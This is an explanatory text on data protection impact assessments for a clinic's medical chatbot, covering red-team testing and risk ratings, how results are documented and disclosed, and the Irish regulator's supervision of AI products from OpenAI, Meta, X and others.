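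The clinic therefore asks nurses who have not seen the first set to write 500 new questions. The chatbot gives unapproved advice four times, a rate of 0.8 per cent (range 0.2 to 2.0 per cent). One answer tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner before a minor procedure. The difference between 0.8 and 0.2 per cent could be chance, but the clinic should base its rating on the new questions because they better reflect what patients will ask.

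For risks that involve an attacker, the new attempts should also come from testers who know how the repair works, because a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail against ones designed to get round it.

A fix can also cause a new failure. A filter that blocks medical advice might block a reply telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, so the testers need to repeat the emergency tests as well, even though the chatbot passed them the first time.

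### Setting the residual risk and deciding

The filter makes bad advice less likely but no less harmful. One dangerous answer in 500 new questions would mean about 20 dangerous answers a month, with a range from fewer than one to about 110. If one in ten patients followed the advice, two people a month could come to serious harm.

The ICO's matrix has no medium level for serious harm, so the rating depends on whether the clinic can justify calling the likelihood of harm "remote". An estimated 20 dangerous answers a month is too many for that, so the residual risk is still high, even though the filter removed more than 90 per cent of the original failures.

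The clinic therefore cannot approve this version. Before abandoning the project or consulting the regulator, it looks for a measure that does not rely on spotting bad advice after the model has written it.

Previously, the clinic had only instructed the model to keep to approved text on medical matters. In the new design, the model chooses from a list of sentences the clinic has approved, and the software shows patients only those sentences and dates and times from the calendar. A doctor has checked every sentence that deals with health. The chatbot can no longer invent a dose, although it can still choose the wrong sentence.

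The testers try another 1,000 new questions. The chatbot picks an unsuitable sentence three times (0.3 per cent, range 0.06 to 0.9 per cent), and a doctor judges that none of the three is dangerous. The worst likely result is that a patient prepares wrongly for a blood test and has to come back. The clinic rates the severity as "some impact" and the likelihood as "reasonable possibility", which makes the residual risk medium.

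The new design has greater drawbacks than the filter did. It passes 6 per cent of ordinary requests to a receptionist, and the conversation feels more like a menu. The clinic should ask whether it still needs a generative model. It concludes that it does, because patients describe what they want in many different ways and its old website menu often sent them to the wrong department.

The clinic then approves the chatbot on four conditions:

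- The new version passes the emergency and identity tests again.
- Only four of the 40 branches use it at first.
- Those branches have enough receptionists for the extra calls.
- A named manager at each branch can switch it off.

Starting with four branches exposes fewer patients if the estimates are wrong, but a high risk to those patients would still be a high risk. The other risks in the DPIA are held to the same standard, so a good result on medical advice would not make up for a chatbot that still revealed appointments to neighbours.

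The redesign and the extra tests take the clinic five weeks longer than it had planned.

### Prior consultation

If the clinic had insisted on releasing the version with the filter, it would first have had to consult its regulator. Article 36, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* (2016), requires this when a DPIA shows that the risk would be high if the controller did nothing to reduce it. Regulators read this more narrowly than its literal wording, which could cover even a project whose safeguards work well. The ICO and the Irish Data Protection Commission, in its guidance *Prior Consultation*, both look at the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards.

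The controller submits the DPIA with a description of the purposes, the safeguards and each company's responsibilities. In the UK, the ICO replies within 10 days to say whether it accepts the case. The regulator then has up to eight weeks from receiving the request to give written advice, and can add six weeks if the case is complex. The ICO pauses its assessment while it waits for missing information, so an incomplete submission can take longer than 14 weeks.

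The ICO may tell the controller to go ahead, advise it to reduce the risk further, issue a formal warning, or restrict or ban the processing. The Irish regulator says it may also use its investigative and enforcement powers in response to a consultation.

Controllers rarely use prior consultation. The ICO (2023) said in a freedom of information response that it received 30 DPIAs under Article 36 between May 2018 and mid-October 2023, and never more than 10 in a year. It received six in the year to March 2023. In an earlier response, the ICO (2023) counted four consultations from that year in which the controller could not reduce a high risk.

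Elsewhere, the number of requests for prior consultation varies so much between countries that differences in risk probably don't explain it. For *The requests for prior consultation*, Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) asked European regulators how many they had received. The figures, which are now old, were 90 in Finland, 35 in Croatia, 30 in Sweden and one in Germany.

Part of the explanation is harmless. The procedure is meant for exceptional cases, and a controller that finds a good enough safeguard, as the clinic did, does not need it. Other controllers may drop their projects.

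Fear of the regulator is another reason. Osiej and Czarnecki report that managers in Poland avoided contact with a regulator that seemed increasingly willing to issue fines. They consider this short-sighted because a favourable opinion practically removes the risk of a later finding against the same processing. That seems too optimistic for a chatbot, since the opinion covers the system the controller described and an update may change how the chatbot behaves.

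Weak assessments probably also keep the number of consultations down. Several EU institutions told the EDPS in García Sánchez's survey that they had never consulted it because their measures always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS had expected few consultations, but more than it received. The survey examined 79 DPIAs from cases where institutions had decided not to consult, and 37 did not properly assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms. Many relied too heavily on information security. An organisation that has not considered how its system could harm people is unlikely to discover that the remaining risk is high.

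Informal contact is much more common. The Irish regulator discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, as Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report on its approach*.

### Who decides

The controller makes the decision, so someone with authority over the whole organisation should sign it. The EDPB's explainer suggests a managing director or chief executive. At the clinic, the head of IT can report that the tests are complete but should not be the one to accept a risk to patients, especially since he also promised the launch date.

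The GDPR requires the controller to seek the data protection officer's advice on a DPIA but not to follow it, so the officer has no veto. CEDPO, a federation of data protection officers, says in its *EDPB DPIA Consultation Response* (2026) that the EDPB's template should make clear that the controller is responsible for the process and that the officer is not expected to produce the DPIA alone. It is also hard for officers to criticise an assessment they wrote themselves.

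The data protection officer's advice still matters because the form has fields for the advice and for how the controller acted on it. If the managing director overrules a warning and a patient comes to harm, the regulator can read both entries, provided someone filled them in. García Sánchez found some record of the officer's input in 45 of the 79 DPIAs, and in several cases the institution had ignored or overruled it. Only 26 of the DPIAs documented the officer's advice on whether to consult the EDPS.

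Pressure to meet a launch date can weaken particular parts of the DPIA. Changing the risk rating from "high" to "medium" can save the clinic 8 to 14 weeks. The retest comes last, so a team that is running late may repeat only the old questions. The team can also list an unfinished measure as "planned" and still use it to lower the rating. This can happen without anyone lying, because "remote" and "reasonable possibility" are loose enough to allow optimistic ratings.

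A second person should review the residual risk rating. Snap's first four DPIAs for My AI recorded a high residual risk to teenagers, which Snap later told the ICO was an error. Anyone who compared that rating with Snap's plan to launch without consulting the ICO should have noticed the contradiction.

Pressure is easier to resist if the clinic's managing director keeps to the thresholds set before testing and records the reason for any change. She can also require an explanation from someone outside the project whenever a rating falls from high to medium. The data protection officer recommends two more weeks of emergency tests and a 30-day limit on stored conversations. The managing director agrees to the tests but keeps the 90-day limit, because a third of the complaints in the clinic's records arrived more than a month after the appointment. She writes that reason next to the officer's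 advice.

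## Recording the results and who gets to see them

The managing director's approval settles the matter inside the clinic, but people outside it may want to know what she approved and why. A patient might complain next spring, or the regulator might ask how the clinic reached its "medium" risk rating. By then the testers may have left and the developer may have replaced the model, so whoever answers will have to rely on what the clinic wrote down at the time.

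### What a red team record contains

Before they start, red teams that test computer networks agree with their host on the scope of the work, the kind of attacker to imitate, the rules and the legal position. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red teams do the same, and finds that they have been less careful about it so far. This agreement is a good way to open the record because it shows what the testers planned to do before anyone knew the results.

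The testers' instructions belong with the results, because a tester told to "ask about common symptoms" will find different faults from one told to "get the chatbot to name a dose". *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 on manual exercises and 190 on automated methods. Some published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

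For each finding, OpenAI asks its outside testers to write down the prompt and the reply, the type of harm, a risk level and the reasons for choosing that level, according to Ahmad and colleagues. That helps a developer understand a fault, but it doesn't show how common the fault is or whether anyone has fixed it. The clinic's entry for invented medical advice could cover those points too:

| Field | Entry |
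|---|---|
| Finding | The chatbot gives medical advice that no doctor at the clinic has approved |
| Version tested | Chatbot 0.8, instructions 12, the developer's August model, emergency filter on |
| Dates | 24 August to 4 September |
| Scope | Everyday typed questions about symptoms and medicines |
| Testers and access | Four testers, two of whom knew how the defences worked; chat window and direct software connection; no access to the model's internals |
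| Attempts | 1,000 questions, each asked once in a fresh conversation |
| Grading rule | Any advice outside the approved text is a failure; a colleague who did not write the question grades the reply, and a doctor rates the danger |
| Failures | 23 (2.3%; range 1.5–3.4%), three of them dangerous; the worst recurred in 6 of 20 repeats |
| First fix | Filter on replies, chatbot 0.9 |
| Retest, 28 to 30 September | 2 failures in the 1,000 old questions; 4 in 500 new ones, one of them dangerous |
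| Second fix | The model can only choose from approved sentences, chatbot 1.0 |
| Retest, 26 to 30 October | 3 unsuitable sentences in 1,000 new questions, none dangerous |
| Not tested | Other languages; conversations of more than ten messages; patients who deliberately press for advice |

The clinic should keep the 977 replies that passed as well as the 23 that failed, so that someone else can check the grading. The last row, which covers tests that nobody ran, is easy to forget because there are no results to put in it. Without it, a reader may assume that the chatbot passed those tests.

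If the clinic compares the chatbot with anything, the record should explain the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, criticises claims that a model scored "above human average" when the report doesn't define how expert the humans were. The clinic could not claim that its chatbot gives better advice than its receptionists unless it had put the same questions to both. The paper also cites companies that tested several variants of a model and tuned them to particular benchmarks. A clinic that tries five versions of a filter should list all five, because the best result may be partly luck.

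### Keeping every version

The chatbot changed twice during testing, and the DPIA changed with it. A version log shows how the clinic's view of the risk developed:

| Version | Date | Author | Reason for the change | Risk from medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 August | Project manager | First complete version, before testing | Medium |
| 1.1 | 7 September | Project manager | Results of the first test; filter planned | High |
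| 1.2 | 2 October | Project manager | Retest of the filter | High |
| 2.0 | 6 November | Project manager, with a doctor | Approved sentences only | Medium |
| 2.1 | 20 November | Project manager | Extra emergency tests, officer's advice, managing director's decision | Medium |

The clinic launches on 23 November with version 2.1 of the DPIA in force. It should save that version as a read-only file, together with the red team record and the version numbers of the chatbot, its instructions and the model. If staff keep editing one document, they will eventually overwrite the version the managing director approved. The EDPB's draft form has fields for a version log and for the date on which a responsible official approved the DPIA.

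Two Danish government agencies, Økonomistyrelsen (public finance) and Statens It (IT), provide a good example of a change log in their assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Their 245-page *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is the second version, dated 23 February 2026, less than three months after the first. Its log lists each changed section and shows that the overall risk level stayed the same. The agencies added the risk that web searches might pass personal data to Microsoft. For work on citizens' cases, they rated this risk high before safeguards and medium after them.

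Even this careful document contains an outdated statement. Near the end, it says it takes account of Microsoft's terms up to 15 November 2024, but elsewhere it cites terms from September 2025, so readers can't be sure which terms the agencies checked for each conclusion. The clinic could avoid this problem by recording the date of every outside document next to the passage that relies on it.

The developer's own documentation may not help much. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found in *AI Transparency Atlas* that developers rarely updated documentation after major changes to their models, and that version tracking was "ad hoc or entirely absent". Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), however, commit to updating their model documentation when the facts change and keeping the old versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

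### Who needs what

Few people need the whole record. A managing director doesn't have time to read thousands of conversations, and a patient deciding whether to use the chatbot doesn't need to see a working attack.

| Audience | What it has to decide | What it should receive | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board or managing director | Whether to release the system | The worst failures, any missed thresholds, the residual risks and the data protection officer's advice | Full transcripts |
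| Regulator | Whether the organisation has met its duties | The DPIA, and earlier versions and test records on request | Very little |
| Business customers | Whether the product suits their purpose, and what they must assess themselves | Known weaknesses, test results for the version they are buying, data flows and retention periods | Working attacks and training methods |
| Outside researchers | Whether the results are sound | Methods and grading rules, plus transcripts under an agreement | Real people's data |
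| Public | Whether to use or trust the system | A short summary with numbers and gaps | Details that would help an attacker |

The clinic is itself a business customer, though it has none of its own. If the model's developer has signed the code, the clinic can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the developer must normally answer within 14 days. Some suppliers also offer help with the DPIA. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) is a template for public bodies that want to use Copilot, and broadly follows a sample from the Irish regulator. A customer should check any wording in such a template about how serious the risks are, because the supplier wants to make a sale.

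### Model reports and system cards

Signatories to the code prepare up to two sets of documents, which have similar names. All signatories prepare model documentation, which the AI Office sees only if it asks. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before the model goes on the market. This report describes the model, the developer's assessment of its systemic risks, and the measures against them. The developer must keep the report up to date. Smaller companies may include less detail.

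A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls these reports "basically system cards". Developers publish a system card alongside a model to explain what the model can do, how they tested it and what risks remain. The main difference is that the full model report goes to the AI Office, and the code requires signatories to publish a summary only "as necessary". Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities that receive a developer's model documentation must protect any trade secrets in it.

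System cards differ a great deal. Mamirov and colleagues compared documents for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety tests, including red teaming by several outside organisations, while xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave companies credit for disclosing external red teaming only if they described what the outside team did and distinguished it from their own employees' work. Readers can use the same rule to judge whether outsiders tested a model.

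### How complete the published reports are

Developers publish a lot about safety but often leave out the details readers need to check their claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most companies disclosed some tests of abilities and risks, but many gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them, and only some let outsiders test their models before release. No company adequately explained how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high test score might partly reflect answers the model had already seen.

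The fall in the average overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers also rewrote many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Mamirov and colleagues used a cheaper method. Software searched for public documents on 50 models, and three language models voted on how fully the documents covered each topic. The largest gaps concerned safety:

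| Topic | Points lost, out of a possible 200 |
|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour | 148 |
| Invented facts | 124 |
| Child safety tests | 116 |

xAI came near the top of this ranking, with about 80 per cent, although it shared last place in the other. The two studies measured different things. Wan and colleagues gave much more weight to training data, computing power and what happens after release, while Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 per cent of the marks to critical risks and safety tests. Red teaming results counted for only 1 per cent, so a developer could leave them out and lose almost nothing.

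A high score also doesn't mean the tests were good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes its own completeness score, warns that developers may present such scores as proof of quality, when the scores measure only the paperwork. In the clinic's case, a complete record of 1,000 badly chosen questions would score better than an incomplete record of 1,000 good ones.

Even less information is available about AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index that identified 13 agents with a very high degree of autonomy. Developers had disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of them. A system card for the underlying model does not supply this missing information.

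More recent reviews reached similar conclusions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, reviewed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models on society and found a "scattered and incomplete landscape". New laws may produce more documents without solving this problem. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the state's frontier AI law requires developers to disclose what they intend to do, with no verification that they do it.

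### The published assessments of Copilot

The GDPR does not require controllers to publish their DPIAs, and few DPIAs of generative AI products are public. The best-known ones concern Microsoft 365 Copilot and come from its public-sector customers. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and other educational institutions, commissioned one from the consultancy Privacy Company. It covered the paid education licence, which lets Copilot search an institution's own documents and is available only to adults.

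| Date | Risks | SURF's advice |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 4 high, 7 groups of lesser risks | Do not use Copilot for now |
| September 2025 | 2 medium, 9 low | Consider limited use, with precautions |
| May 2026 | 2 medium remaining | Unchanged |

SURF published the first assessment in full, at 213 pages. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that SURF would withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft dealt with the four high risks. A parallel assessment for the Dutch central government also found four high risks. One, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart*, was that incorrect personal data in generated texts might harm people economically or socially. The government's assessors also found that Microsoft processed some data outside its customers' instructions and was not open about it.

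By September 2025, Microsoft had taken or promised enough measures for the assessors to lower all four ratings. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists the two risks that were still medium. One was inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's replies. The other was that Microsoft kept pseudonymised usage data for 18 months.

The update ran to 217 pages and drew on tests of the product as well as Microsoft's explanations. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that the assessors intercepted network traffic and recorded 208 types of usage event. In one test, Copilot listed five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same article as the source for all five. The assessors also criticised a new filter for "workplace harms". Microsoft had published only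 four sentences about the filter's purpose.

The lower ratings are conditional. Privacy Company warned that the risks rated low would be low only if institutions took the recommended measures, such as blocking access to Bing, and that those rated medium could become high again if Microsoft did too little. SURF asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data, which would give the next assessment some evidence from daily use.

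The latest result comes from Kimmijser (2026), Microsoft's public sector lead in the Netherlands, who writes in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the reassessment in May left the same two medium risks and the same advice. Microsoft maintains that Copilot can be used in line with the GDPR. The rating for retention fell from high to medium after Microsoft explained more about why it needed the data, but the retention period is still up to 18 months. An explanation can justify a lower rating if it shows that the data is necessary, but it doesn't shorten the time in which someone could misuse the data.

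The Danish agencies reached a similar overall rating of low to medium. They covered only three uses: internal casework, a support chat for staff, and drafting letters and decisions for citizens. They excluded chatbots that citizens would use themselves. Each authority has to add its own circumstances, and the columns for who will carry out the 19 safeguards and by when are blank. An authority that copied the rating without filling in those columns would be relying on safeguards that nobody had agreed to provide.

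### The dispute over disclosure

The Copilot assessments are a good argument for publishing such work. Institutions that could not have afforded the tests could read the results, and Microsoft had to answer specific criticisms that its customers could see. But SURF risked less by publishing than a developer would, because the product was Microsoft's.

Developers have three main reasons to withhold results. The first is security. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known way round a model's defences can help people misuse the model. The risk depends on whether the developer can fix the weakness. Once the clinic's login code works, the clinic can safely disclose that a name and date of birth used to be enough to learn about an appointment. A weakness that the clinic can't fix is harder to handle, because patients need to know about the danger but describing it may help an attacker.

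Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed documents can also reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as a developer's training methods, data sources and design. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, although companies that sell to businesses, as IBM does, tend to be more open. The objection is weaker for red teaming, because a competitor who knows how many attacks a model withstood learns little about how the developer trained it.

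Finally, test records may contain personal data. The clinic's testers used fictitious patients, so their transcripts are mostly harmless. A developer that extracts real email addresses from its model should publish how many it found but leave the addresses out of the report, because including them would expose them again.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of disclosure to outside evaluators, from statements about the developer's internal tests to red team transcripts and full reports with methods, thresholds and results. The paper suggests removing sensitive details that are not essential to the results and restricting who may read the riskiest reports. The code makes a similar compromise, with a full report for the AI Office and a summary for the public. Microsoft has a comparable arrangement with SURF,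 which knows about some planned improvements that the public does not.

Confidential submission protects secrets, but the public then has to trust the regulator or assessor who reads the documents. This approach works best when the public version contains enough detail to reveal a weak test. Patients would learn nothing from a statement that the clinic's chatbot "has undergone rigorous safety testing." The clinic could publish this instead: "In October, we asked the chatbot 1,000 everyday medical questions. It chose an unsuitable reply three times, and a doctor judged that none of the three was dangerous. We have not tested it in other languages or in long conversations." This version reveals no attack methods, trade secrets or patient data, and patients who write in another language would know to phone instead.

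## Talking to the regulator before launch

The clinic rated its residual risk as medium, so it had no duty to consult its data protection regulator before launch, but it could have asked for a meeting anyway. In Ireland, such voluntary contact is a large part of the regulator's work and has led to changes in several well-known AI products before Europeans could use them.

### How supervision works in Ireland

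Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one regulator, its "lead supervisory authority", in the country where it has its main establishment. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so their lead authority is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which had 295 staff at the end of 2025.

The DPC keeps supervision separate from its formal inquiries. In its September 2026 report on AI, the Data Protection Commission describes supervision as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" that companies enter voluntarily, so that it can influence a product's design before any processing starts. The cases it has published mostly follow the same course:

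1. The company tells the DPC about a planned product, or the DPC hears about it and asks.
2. The company sends its DPIA and other documents.
3. DPC staff ask questions and sometimes want to see the product working.
4. The DPC recommends changes, often after talking to other European regulators.
5. The company replies with the changes it will make, and decides whether to launch.
6. The DPC continues to monitor the product and may require a report on how well the safeguards work.

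None of these steps gives the company permission. The law firm MHC's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes the regulator's warning that early contact is not "carte blanche or advance approval". DPC staff can also move to enforcement if they think a company is breaking the law or is about to.

Talking to the regulator is voluntary, but the regulator often makes the first contact. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 352 supervision engagements directly related to multinational technology companies in 2025 and started 200 of them itself, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A company may decline to cooperate, but the DPC may still learn about its plans. In 2024, the DPC contacted Ireland's tax authority after learning from media reports that the authority wanted to try out drones.

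### Five years of AI supervision

The number of engagements has grown quickly, though AI accounts for only part of the growth. The 2024 figures come from the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All supervision engagements | 757 | 1,222 |
| Multinational technology | 421 | 498 |
| Charities, public sector and law enforcement | 84 | 433 |
| Supervision meetings | 291 | 280 |

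Three-quarters of the increase came from charities, public bodies and law enforcement. Engagements in multinational technology rose by 18 per cent, and the total number of meetings fell slightly.

Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services, including language models, age checks, facial recognition and agents, from companies such as Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. Linkomies reported from a conference in Dublin that by May 2026 AI made up 25 per cent of the DPC's contact with controllers, and that generative AI made up 79 per cent of that share. Generative AI therefore accounted for about a fifth of all contact.

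The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) reports that most of its AI engagements ended with recommendations. The most common subject was transparency, or what a company tells people about how it uses their data, which came up in 72 per cent of supervision outcomes (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). The DPC's other main concerns include the legal basis for training, people's right to object, how much data companies use, and children.

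### Common faults in the documents

Some companies write a privacy notice that users can't easily find, that addresses somebody other than the user, or that sits in a feature few people open. Others plan to explain the processing after it has started, which the DPC rejects because the GDPR requires the explanation first. Companies sometimes have a reason for saying little. For example, a fraud detection system is easier to evade once criminals know how it works.

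The online marketplace Etsy's customer support chatbot is the closest published case to the clinic's. Etsy bought the chatbot from another company, supplied it with help articles and past customer queries, and set it not to chat about anything else. The DPC still found that Etsy didn't tell customers clearly enough what data the chatbot would process or how long Etsy would keep it. Etsy added a link to the opening screen and put the retention periods, including those for chat transcripts, in its privacy policy. Before anyone asks, the clinic could tell patients on the first screen that a developer's servers receive their messages and that the clinic keeps them for 90 days.

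Two mistakes the DPC has found outside AI are just as easy to make with a chatbot. In 2024 a local council sent the DPC a DPIA for street cameras. It correctly identified the risk of excessive surveillance, including of people in their homes, but listed the scheme's popularity with residents as a mitigation. The DPC replied that public support doesn't reduce the risk to the people on camera, and recommended moving some cameras and removing others. The same objection would apply to a clinic that cited its chatbot's popularity with patients as a mitigation for a privacy risk. In a later review of supermarkets, the DPC found that one company had based its record of data processing on a UK template, and that the record didn't properly reflect the company's Irish operations.

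Timing matters as much as content. When Inland Fisheries Ireland consulted the DPC about body cameras for its inspectors, it had already bought the cameras and organised the training. The DPC then advised that existing fisheries law gave it no adequate basis for using the footage to investigate offences. Companies that come earlier should still allow several months:

| Product | First contact | Start in the EU | Time between |
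|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's facial recognition against scam advertisements | September 2024 | March 2025 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| Etsy's chatbot | March 2025 | September 2025 | 6 months |
| LinkedIn's AI training | March 2025 | November 2025 (planned) | 8 months |

Compulsory prior consultation has a legal limit of 14 weeks, not counting pauses for missing information, so the voluntary route can take longer. The companies probably spent some of the time shown in the table on their own development work.

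### ChatGPT Agent

In February 2025 OpenAI told the DPC that it planned to offer ChatGPT Agent in the EU. The agent carries out multi-step tasks, such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant table. OpenAI had trained it to ask the user before taking a significant action, such as completing a booking or logging in to a private account. The user could take over for that step and then hand control back.

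The DPC read OpenAI's DPIA, which described the protections for users. It then asked for a technical demonstration of the system behind the product, so that its staff could see those protections for themselves. A demonstration is a better check than reading the DPIA, but a company that runs its own demonstration largely controls what the regulator sees, so it cannot replace testers who are trying to make the agent fail.

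The DPC concluded that OpenAI needed to explain the agent better, since the technology was new to most users. OpenAI revised the safety and privacy section of its help pages and linked to it from the screens that introduce the agent. It also added a warning there that users should monitor the agent, because they were giving it significant authority to act for them. The agent launched in the EU in July 2025.

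All the changes the DPC lists concern what OpenAI tells users, not what the agent can do. That may have been enough for a product that books tables, but warning users doesn't protect other people whose data the agent reads. Those people became the DPC's main concern as companies began connecting agents to email and private messages.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) describes the regulator's recent talks with several global technology companies. Some of them had planned to train their models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach. If a woman writes to her brother about her divorce and he has connected an agent to his inbox, she has no way of knowing that her message might become training data. The DPC told the companies that training on private communications breaches the GDPR,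 and they committed not to do it.

The talks have made less progress on special category data, such as health records in an app that an agent can open. Several companies have promised not to train on it, and the DPC is still negotiating over this and other issues.

### Meta's training on public posts

Meta wanted to train its language model on posts and other content that adults in the EU had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024 it paused the plan at the DPC's request. It came back in February 2025 with new documents, and after further talks it made these changes:

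- It told users about the training more clearly, with notifications to all of them in both 2024 and 2025.
- It made the objection form easier to use and ensured that it worked inside the apps and in every European country.
- It gave people more notice, and told them how to make all their published posts private so that it would not train on them.
- It improved its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and filtering the model's output.

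Meta must also report to the DPC on how appropriate its safeguards are after it completes a training run with European data. The DPC stresses that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data.

The main dispute was whether Meta had to ask people before using their public posts, as privacy campaigners including the Austrian group noyb argued. Meta relied on its legitimate interests, so it could use a person's posts unless that person objected. The DPC's recommendations made it easier to object but did not change this default, so Meta still included people who ignored the notifications or had stopped using their accounts years ago. A better objection form also doesn't help someone who has no account but appears in a friend's public post.

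LinkedIn's plan to train on its members' data went through a similar process in 2025 and also kept an opt-out, but LinkedIn made more concessions. It used fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, strengthened its measures to exclude members under 18, and filtered out pages and groups likely to contain sensitive information, such as trade union content. Using less data protects everyone, including people who never read a notice. LinkedIn must report on its safeguards within five months of starting, and the DPC has said it sees no need for further intervention "at present".

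### X, Grok and the High Court

X, formerly Twitter, had shared a DPIA with the DPC for its plan to train the Grok chatbot on users' public posts. X processed European users' posts for this training between 7 May and 1 August 2024. Despite the DPIA, the DPC considered that the training put those users' fundamental rights at risk.

On 8 August the DPC urgently asked the Irish High Court to prohibit X from processing public posts to train Grok. It applied under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which allows the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when people's rights need urgent protection. The DPC had never used this power before.

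The judge, Leonie Reynolds, accepted that the case was urgent. X then agreed to suspend its processing of the posts from those three months, and the Data Protection Commission announced the agreement in *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made the commitment permanent and the court struck out the case.

Because X backed down, the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. The DPC pursued the wider question by asking the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which led to the rules on when a developer may call a model anonymous, and by opening a formal inquiry in 2025 into X's use of European users' data for AI training. The images Grok generates have since led to separate investigations.

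The case shows that sending in a DPIA does not end the process. The regulator can disagree with the document, and a company that describes its processing in detail has shown the regulator what to object to. The case also shows the limits of acting late, because X could stop using the posts, but taking them out of a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

Meta and X both wanted to train AI models on public posts, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) objected to both plans within the same few months. The companies differed mostly in how much they cooperated. Meta paused when asked, kept negotiating and was eventually able to go ahead, while the DPC had to go to court to stop X.

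### Sandboxes, advance review and approval

Other regulators offer companies more certainty in exchange for a more formal process. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's guidance. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox for AI or take part in a joint one. Authorities cannot fine a participant under the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The same applies to fines under data protection law if the data protection regulator was actively involved. The company is still liable for any damage it causes to other people.

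The UK's ICO has run a sandbox for data protection since 2019. The ICO can give a participant a "statement of regulatory comfort", which records that it saw no sign of a breach in what it examined. It also publishes reports on completed projects, so other companies can learn from them.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission offers something closer to a ruling through its prior adequacy review, which began as a pilot in 2023. A company that is unsure how the law applies to a new service can ask the commission before launch, and the two agree on safeguards. If the company implements them, the commission will not penalise it over the matters it reviewed, provided that the company described the service honestly and the circumstances stay the same.

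That last condition is difficult for generative AI. A developer may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year, and each new version could behave differently from the one the commission reviewed. The clinic's chatbot went through three versions in three months. A company in its position would have to keep checking whether the promise still covered its product.

Members of the US Congress want to go further for the most advanced models. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer compared three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside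 AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff's bill would require a developer to wait for the regulator's approval before release, whereas under Irish supervision a company may launch unless someone stops it. Requiring approval protects the public better when a mistake would be catastrophic or impossible to undo. But it would heavily burden a regulator that had to examine every booking chatbot, which is presumably why the bills concentrate on the most advanced models.

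### The case for and against supervision

The best argument for the Irish model is speed. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google more than €400 million over complaints dating back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Google had changed several of its practices by then, but a penalty eight years later does little for the people who complained. By contrast, OpenAI changed ChatGPT Agent's notices within five months, before any European had used the product.

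A company that agrees to a change is also unlikely to fight it in court. In April 2025 the DPC ordered TikTok to make its transfers of European users' data to China comply with the law within six months or suspend them. TikTok appealed, and in November the High Court put the orders on hold until it could hear the appeal.

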